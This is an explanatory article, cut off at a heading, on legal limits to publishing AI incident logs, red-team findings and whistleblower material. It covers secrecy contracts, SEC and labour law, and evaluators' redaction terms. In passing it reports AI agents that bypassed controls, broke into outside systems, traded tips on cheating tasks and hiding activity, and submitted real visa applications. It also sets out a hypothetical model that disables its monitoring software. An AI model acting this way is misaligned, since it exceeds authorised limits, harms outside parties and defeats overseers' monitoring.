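# Legal limits on publishing AI incident logs, red-team findings and whistleblower material

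## The material in question and the ways law can limit its publication

Evidence that an artificial intelligence system has failed, or could fail dangerously, is usually private at first. The company that built the system has the logs, a security researcher has the test results, and an employee has the emails. Whether the public sees any of it depends partly on contract, trade secret, computer-access, copyright, privacy and national security law, and on the rules for court files and government records. Most of these rules are older than the AI industry and were written for other purposes.

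The subject drew wide attention in 2026. In July OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had bypassed its internal controls and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Google, Meta and Anthropic also revealed that some of their models had attacked outside computers. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

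### Three kinds of material

An incident log records what an AI system did during a failure. It may be a raw transcript, a system log or a written incident report. In late August 2026, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The agents, about half of them under names such as "OpenAIResearcher", had turned the site into a message board where they traded tips on cheating at tasks and hiding what they did, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. The researchers could see only what the site exposed. They lacked the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while working towards an answer, and expected it to reveal much more about the agents' motives, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German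 coding forum*. OpenAI officials had known of the episode for weeks. The company later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

In October 2026 three federal agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practices advise developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the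 limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Hoefer also notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report to prove what the company knew and when, because it records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short.

A red-team finding is a result of testing an AI system for dangerous, insecure or unintended behaviour. The testers may work for the developer, come at its invitation or have no connection with it. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, told OpenAI of a flaw in ChatGPT. On a device that an attacker had already compromised, the flaw exposed the user's entire chat history and let the attacker act unseen in the user's browser sessions. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*,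 the message sat in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, until a foundation analyst contacted friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, paid $500 and mentioned the fix in its release notes without details.

Whistleblower material consists of documents or testimony that an insider discloses to show danger or wrongdoing. The same newspaper story draws on such material. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Reporters saw the messages and spoke to workers who were not authorized to discuss them publicly.

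The developer usually has the fullest record of an incident, because the system runs under its control. Outside testers have whatever their tests produced, and users have the transcripts of their own conversations. Regulators have the reports that companies file with them, and courts have the evidence submitted in lawsuits. Victims may also have part of the record. In May and August 2026, after a practice version of a government form failed to load, a model that Anthropic was testing found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department has the applications, and Anthropic has the model's logs. Anthropic informed the government and published an account of several such incidents, but the account did not name the systems involved, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

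### Four ways of limiting publication

Law can keep such material from the public in four ways, and a single document may run into several of them.

The most direct way to limit publication is to bind the speaker to secrecy. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information, and a company can sue an employee who breaks one. Statutes impose similar duties without a signed agreement, for example on officials who handle confidential business data. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so an employee's NDA does not bind a newspaper that receives the employee's emails.

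Law can also punish the way someone obtained the material, whether or not they publish it. Trade secret law penalises theft and breach of confidence, computer-access law penalises entry without permission, and copyright law penalises breaking technical locks. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI's security chief called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500, as The New York Times reported. Another company might have sued them over the entry. An article that explains such a flaw may also prove how the testers found it.

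Another way is to exempt the government's copy from public-records requests. Freedom-of-information law ordinarily lets anyone ask an agency for its documents, and an exemption allows or requires the agency to withhold one. The exemption does not by itself prohibit the company, an employee, a victim or a journalist from publishing the same facts, or even the same document. If the State Department refused to release its file on the visa applications, Anthropic could still publish its logs, and a reporter who got the file elsewhere would not violate freedom-of-information law by printing it. An official who leaked the file might be punished, but under a separate secrecy statute or the terms of the job.

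Finally, the law may leave the person who discloses without protection. Most American employees work at will, meaning their employer may dismiss them for any reason that no statute or contract forbids. They can therefore lose their jobs over a lawful disclosure unless it is a protected disclosure, one for which the law forbids retaliation because of its content and recipient. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI has not said what the material was, so outsiders cannot judge whether whistleblower law covered the disclosure. Their choice of recipient would probably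 have weakened any claim to protection. California's statute on frontier AI protects safety staff who go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain superiors and colleagues, and the list in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) includes neither the press nor outside organisations.

### Prior restraint and the guarantees of free speech

The law can limit publication before or after it happens. A prior restraint is an order, typically an injunction, that stops publication in advance. Later liability means damages, a fine or a prosecution once the information is out. A speaker who faces only later liability can decide that the disclosure is worth the penalty, and the public sees the material. A prior restraint keeps the material from the public, and a judge has to predict the harm a text would cause when few people have read it. Anyone who publishes despite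 the order risks punishment for contempt of court, and in the United States generally cannot escape it by showing that the injunction was unconstitutional. Later liability also has a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech for fear of legal or professional consequences.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". It restrains government at every level, including courts that issue injunctions. The Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints, which block speech before publication, are unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Courts also closely scrutinize penalties imposed after publication for truthful speech on public matters, though they uphold some. The amendment does not bind private employers, so an AI company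 that fires an employee for talking to a reporter does not violate it, and courts will normally enforce a confidentiality agreement that an employee signed voluntarily.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the member states of the Council of Europe, protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". Unlike the First Amendment, it lists the grounds on which a state may restrict that freedom, including preventing the disclosure of confidential information. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a listed aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights treats necessity as a question of proportion, weighing the public interest in the material against the harm from disclosure and the severity of the sanction. It allows prior restraints but examines them with special care. Article 10 covers more employees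 than the First Amendment because the court also applies it to dismissals by private employers. If a state's courts uphold an unjustified dismissal, the state has failed to protect the employee's freedom of expression.

### What US law requires developers to disclose

A right to publish is of limited use if only the developer has the evidence and chooses not to release it. In the United States, AI developers have no general duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has caused no concrete harm, so they can often stay silent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful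 models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, but those reports go to an authority. Officials generally use "incident reporting" in this sense. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines it as formal notification to a designated government body.

Older laws cover some AI incidents. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. The rules concern threats to the company's own systems and data, so they would not obviously apply if its model attacked someone else's server. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal statutes add duties in fields such as health care and finance. The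 Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, for instance by concealing a known weakness, but this power does not set a deadline for disclosing incidents.

The White House has asked for more disclosure without new legislation. After the visa applications came to light, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in September 2026, declared that developers have a national security duty to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. The report in UA.News mentions no means of monitoring compliance and no penalty. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting a few days later, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By November, its officials were urging agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months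 so that fear of enforcement would not discourage reporting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. These measures all concern notice to the federal government. The accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and Democrats who want binding rules face an uphill battle even after they take over Congress in 2027, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

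The public therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour, the earliest from October 2025. Employees can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not comprehensive and did not reflect the full severity of the incidents the framework covers. It also noted that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for such disclosures, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

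Much of the rest comes from leaks and outside investigation. Outsiders found the DseWiki edits, and insiders showed reporters the emails about monitoring. Insiders also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

The table lists the mechanisms that can block or punish publication by these routes, with the usual sanctions in the United States unless a row names another place.

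| Mechanism | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | People who signed it | Revealing information that the contract covers | Dismissal, damages, injunction |
| Non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise a company) | People who signed it | Criticism, even if it reveals nothing secret | Damages, loss of promised money or shares |
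| Trade secret law | Anyone who takes a secret improperly, or passes it on knowing that someone did | Improper acquisition, use or disclosure | Injunction, damages; prosecution in serious cases |
| Computer-access law | Anyone who enters a computer system | Entry without authorisation | Damages, prosecution |
| Copyright law | Anyone who copies protected material or breaks a technical lock | Copying or circumvention without permission or an exception | Removal of the material, damages, injunction |
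| Terms of use | Account holders | Testing or publication that the terms forbid | Loss of the account, contract claim |
| Public-records exemption | The agency that holds the document | A request for the document | Refusal of the request; no penalty for other publishers |
| Secrecy duties of officials | Government staff | Unauthorised release of confidential information | Dismissal, prosecution |
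| Privacy law | Holders and publishers of personal data | Disclosure of data about identifiable people | Damages; large regulatory fines in the EU |
| Sealing and protective orders | The parties to a case and others whom the order names | Release of material under the order | Punishment for contempt of court |
| Defamation law | Anyone who publishes | A false statement of fact that damages a reputation | Damages |
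| National security law | Mainly people with access to classified information; in some cases anyone | Disclosure of classified or controlled information | Loss of clearance, prosecution |
| Absence of whistleblower protection | Insiders | Disclosure of unprotected content, or to an unprotected recipient | Dismissal or other retaliation, with no legal remedy |

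## Secrecy agreements signed by employees and invited testers

Contracts are usually the first legal limit on publication to apply. Employees of AI companies typically sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join, and outside testers typically sign one before getting access to an unreleased model, so both agree to secrecy before they know what they will find.

### How the contracts work

An NDA defines confidential information, and the outcome of many disputes depends on that definition. Technology companies tend to define the term as anything the employee learns at work, except what is already public or what the employee lawfully learned elsewhere. An email about a skipped safety test fits that definition even if it contains nothing a competitor could use. An NDA can therefore cover much more than trade secret law does.

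To win damages for breach, a company has to prove that a valid contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the contract covered the disclosure and that the disclosure caused it a loss. Loss is often the hardest of these to prove. If a former engineer reveals that a model escaped from its test environment, some customers may leave, but the company would struggle to show how many left because of the disclosure. Some contracts avoid this problem by setting a sum in advance for each breach. Courts enforce the sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, but not if it is a penalty.

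A company can also ask for an injunction, but it generally has to show that money would not repair the harm. Many NDAs include a statement by the employee that any breach would cause irreparable harm, though judges need not accept it. An injunction is most useful before publication. Once a newspaper has printed leaked emails, the company can still sue the person who supplied them, but it cannot make the emails secret again.

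People who sign secrecy agreements have less First Amendment protection than newspapers do, because courts often treat a voluntary promise of silence as a waiver of the right to speak. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect even newspapers from being sued over a broken promise. Two newspapers had printed a source's name after promising to withhold it.

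A publisher that has not signed a secrecy agreement may still be sued for tortious interference, which means knowingly inducing someone to break a contract. In 1995 CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, after the network's lawyers warned that it could be sued for interfering with his confidentiality agreement. CBS broadcast the full interview in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal published Wigand's testimony. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand himself.

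To enforce a non-disparagement agreement, a company need only show that the person made a critical statement that the contract forbids. Truth is usually no defence, though it would be in a defamation case. Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for signing. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed such an agreement when she left in 2017. When her memoir *Careless People* came out in March 2025, Meta, Facebook's owner, took her to private arbitration, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The agreement reportedly set damages of $50,000 for each breach. Her publisher had not signed the agreement and went on selling the book, which became a bestseller.

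A company may not need to sue to enforce a secrecy agreement if the contract puts vested equity at risk. Start-up employees receive much of their pay as shares or similar units that vest, or become theirs, over several years. The contract may let the company cancel vested units, or bar the holder from selling them, if the holder refuses to sign a release or later breaks a promise. The former employee then has to go to court to get the units back.

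An employee who must promise not to criticize the company or lose vested equity units would have reasonable arguments against that condition. Contract law normally requires an exchange, and a company that offers people only what they already own gives them nothing for their new promise. California also forbids employers to require a release of claims before paying wages already due. The company can reply that the units were conditional from the start. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many start-ups, may be receptive to that reply. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's Supreme Court enforced a partnership agreement under which former partners lost deferred payments if they competed with the firm, without reviewing whether the condition was reasonable. That case concerned competition, and it is uncertain whether Delaware judges would treat a penalty for criticism the same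 way.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI used all of these terms in the papers it gave departing staff. Vox published the details on 17 May. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. That equity consisted of "profit participation units", a claim on the future profits of OpenAI's commercial arm, which holders could turn into cash mainly through sales the company arranged.

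Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left the month before because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He refused to sign the agreement. The New York Times later reported that his units were worth about $1.7 million, and he said they made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal also helped expose the terms, because he could say publicly that he had given up money to stay free to criticise, while former colleagues who had signed could not discuss the agreement.

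The day after the Vox article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. A few days later Vox published some of the documents. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held the units, and those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel the units. A termination letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release in order to keep the units, and in emails staff pressed people to sign within days. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the provisions, but the emails show that staff used the threat, even if the company never carried it out.

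OpenAI backed down that week, telling former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo could keep his units, but the confidentiality duties stayed in force.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

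- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff voice concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

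The last request went furthest, because under it an NDA would only have required people to try other channels before going public. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline, but it did not adopt the four commitments.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements were illegal. According to the letter, the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, contained no exception for reports of securities violations and made staff waive the rewards Congress had created for such reports. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to review every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, to have the company notify staff of their rights and to fine it for each improper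 agreement. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

Companies have changed their policies since then, mostly on criticism of the company. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns that October, and its former employees now criticize it openly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and published an essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson wrote that such resignations had become "something of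 a cliché" and that the companies were not being nearly careful enough.

OpenAI still enforces its confidentiality rules, and in the same week it dismissed the three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material with an outside organisation. A former employee can now call the company reckless without risking vested equity, but someone who discloses logs to support that criticism still faces dismissal or a claim for breach.

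### Limits that US law sets on secrecy contracts

The SEC complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the commission adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC need not show that the agreement silenced anyone. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the form had stopped from contacting it. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements required departing employees to waive whistleblower awards.

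SEC Rule 21F-17 protects outsiders as well as employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million for asking clients to sign settlement terms that kept them from contacting the SEC voluntarily. An invited tester would presumably have the same protection. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. If an AI company tells investors that its safeguards work while its logs show that they do not, an employee can take the logs to the SEC whatever the NDA provides. If the company has told investors nothing false, a dangerous model may not involve a securities violation. The rule does not protect people who go to the press, and only the SEC can enforce it.

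The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) is broader in some respects. It protects the right of most private-sector employees, with or without a union, to act together over pay and working conditions, and an employer breaks the law if its contracts interfere with that right. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that a Michigan hospital broke the law merely by offering eleven employees severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board's position tends to shift with the party that holds the White House. It tolerated similar terms in 2020, and in February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the 2023 ruling.

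The National Labor Relations Act leaves out supervisors, managers and independent contractors, so it protects neither the head of a safety team nor a freelance bug hunter. It also protects complaints about working conditions more readily than complaints about products. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television station who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes, because the leaflets did not mention their labour dispute with the station. Engineers who object together to a release schedule that leaves no time for testing are probably talking about their working conditions, but an engineer who publishes a transcript of a model's misbehaviour probably is not.

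Judges can also refuse to enforce a contract on public policy grounds, when the harm from enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in doing so. This limit is not restricted to particular people or topics. Sperry-Sun, a company that surveyed oil wells, was in a position like an invited tester's when it promised a client to keep its results confidential. Its survey showed that the client's well slanted under a neighbour's land, and Sperry-Sun told the neighbour, not the police. The client sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped to conceal a crime.

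The doctrine gives people little assurance before they disclose, because a judge weighs the interests only afterward. It is weakest for people who take more than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a contract claim against an employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of company files to prove fraud against the government. The judges accepted that an exception for whistleblowers might exist, but found the copying too indiscriminate to qualify. They did not say how much she could safely have taken. A person who sends a newspaper a whole folder of AI incident logs would face the same objection, and would have an even harder case because a newspaper is not an official recipient.

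Statutes protect some disclosures by people who have signed secrecy agreements. Federal trade secret law gives people immunity for certain confidential reports to officials, and California bars the largest AI developers from using contracts to block certain safety reports. Other bills would void more agreements.

### Testers who work by invitation

Outside testers don't risk losing a job at the company, but they need its permission to see unreleased models and internal records. The company can ask for confidentiality in return, and the terms vary widely.

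Bug bounties are the oldest arrangement. OpenAI asks people who report a vulnerability not to share the details while it works on a fix, and promises to keep the report confidential. On its public bounty page, it also offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its guidelines. A researcher can give up the reward and publish at once, but risks losing the safe harbour.

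Invitation-only bounties are stricter. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings. If OpenAI had paid the prize and left the weakness in place, the NDA would have barred the winner from telling the public. The secrecy still had a sound purpose, because publishing a working prompt would help people misuse the model.

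Specialist organisations that assessed whole models long depended on the developer to report their results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to government institutes in the United States and Britain and to independent groups. It reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", and the company decided what was relevant.

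In autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, several evaluators obtained better terms through difficult negotiations. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. To judge a model's risks, a reviewer may need information that the company regards as crucial intellectual property.

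On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact information in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

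OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. The terms vary by assessor, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the most detailed account.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce staff may read raw chains of thought and work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish anything about the results on internal-only models. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but an unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce keeps editorial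 control and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

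The other two members of the group are METR and the AI company Goodfire. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training. It will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

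| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the company can keep out | What testers can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's invitation-only biology bounty, 2025 | OpenAI | All prompts, answers and findings | Nothing without permission |
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, by giving or refusing approval | Anything, by refusing approval | Not announced |
| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | METR | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether the redactions were justified |
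| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo Research | Confidential information; unconfirmed statements by staff | How the limits affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the limits meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The terms also affect employees. Outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, so they can speak to METR without breaching their own NDAs. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the Apollo team, the assessors must bring in the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, which produced the story, that assessors can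 ask to speak to people outside the list. An employee who wanted to raise a concern confidentially would still have reason to avoid the assessors.

### What redaction costs the reader

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how such terms work in practice. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It publishes a redacted version of each report and gives METR a fuller one.

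Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

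METR also reported that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Readers of METR's review know to lower their estimate, but not by how much, because they cannot see what the monitors missed or whether the failures were trivial. They also cannot check METR's judgement or compare Anthropic's lapses with those of other companies. Even a tester free to publish any opinion could not have fixed this, because Anthropic had made the cuts in the document under review.

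The next review was redacted much more heavily. For eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how they could present more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

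According to METR's statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions on risk freely but cut much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the withheld evidence allowed several plausible readings and that its researchers were very unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. METR included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

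Anthropic's public August report gave less detail than the private version about a figure the company had tied to its safety commitments, the speed-up that its research gained from AI. The public version put the speed-up at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was probably lower but might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it hid how close the company was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they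 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The narrower right to redact that Anthropic announced in October did not apply to these redactions. For the work on acceleration, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work had begun well before the new programme and was separate from it. Even under the new categories, Anthropic might still have been able to redact the evidence, because it lists information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and much of the evidence on the speed of AI research is of that kind.

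### The dispute over the terms

Companies have good reasons to want some control. A detailed account of how a model evades its monitors could help an attacker, or could teach later models to do the same if it ended up in their training data. Figures on training methods would help competitors, including any that take less care over safety. A company that could not protect such information would probably refuse evaluators access, since no general American law requires it to admit them. The researchers who found the agents on DseWiki had signed nothing and could publish all they had, but they never saw the agents' chains of thought. Transluce will see chains of thought in exchange for accepting restrictions on what it can publish.

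Evaluators under contract have also published unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The three reviews of 2026 suggest that Anthropic's terms have limited the public's access to evidence more than to evaluators' conclusions.

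Critics object mainly to the companies' power over the process. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, decides whether to grant their requests for further access and selects the employees with whom Apollo may speak. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the access it received is not comparable. According to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment yet exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships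 over time.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October made a related objection. They had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and they argued that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. The researchers have an obvious grievance against the company, but Transluce's published terms support part of their argument. The ban on results from internal-only models excludes the systems outsiders know least about, and OpenAI's agents had caused trouble during internal testing.

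Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill, which weakens their right to complain about redactions. An evaluator that complains too freely may not be invited back, and METR, Transluce and Apollo all need continued access to do their work. There is no public evidence that any of them has softened a finding for this reason, but readers could hardly tell, because they cannot see the underlying evidence.

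If a redaction hid a serious danger, Transluce could tell the public that something important was missing, but not what it was. Rule 21F-17 would still let its staff take evidence of securities fraud to the SEC, and a court might excuse disclosing a crime on public policy grounds. For other dangers, Transluce can go to the board committee that receives its unredacted report. The committee can press OpenAI to act but has no duty to tell the public.

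## Trade secret law and the press

A newspaper can break trade secret law even if it never signed a secrecy agreement. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws let a company sue anyone who publishes a secret with reason to know that the source had a duty to keep it. The federal act has no exception for journalists, so a publisher has to rely mainly on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided how far the amendment protects someone who publishes a leaked trade secret.

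In a hypothetical case, an AI company tests a model that will act as an agent in customers' computer systems, including hospitals'. In 31 of 200 trials, the model switches off the software that monitors it. The company's red team describes this result in a 40-page report, along with the prompts that triggered the behaviour, the design of the monitoring software and the training method that the team blames. Executives release the model anyway, and an engineer emails the report to a newspaper. The engineer signed an NDA on joining the company, every page of the report is marked "confidential", and only 60 employees can open the file.

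### What counts as a trade secret

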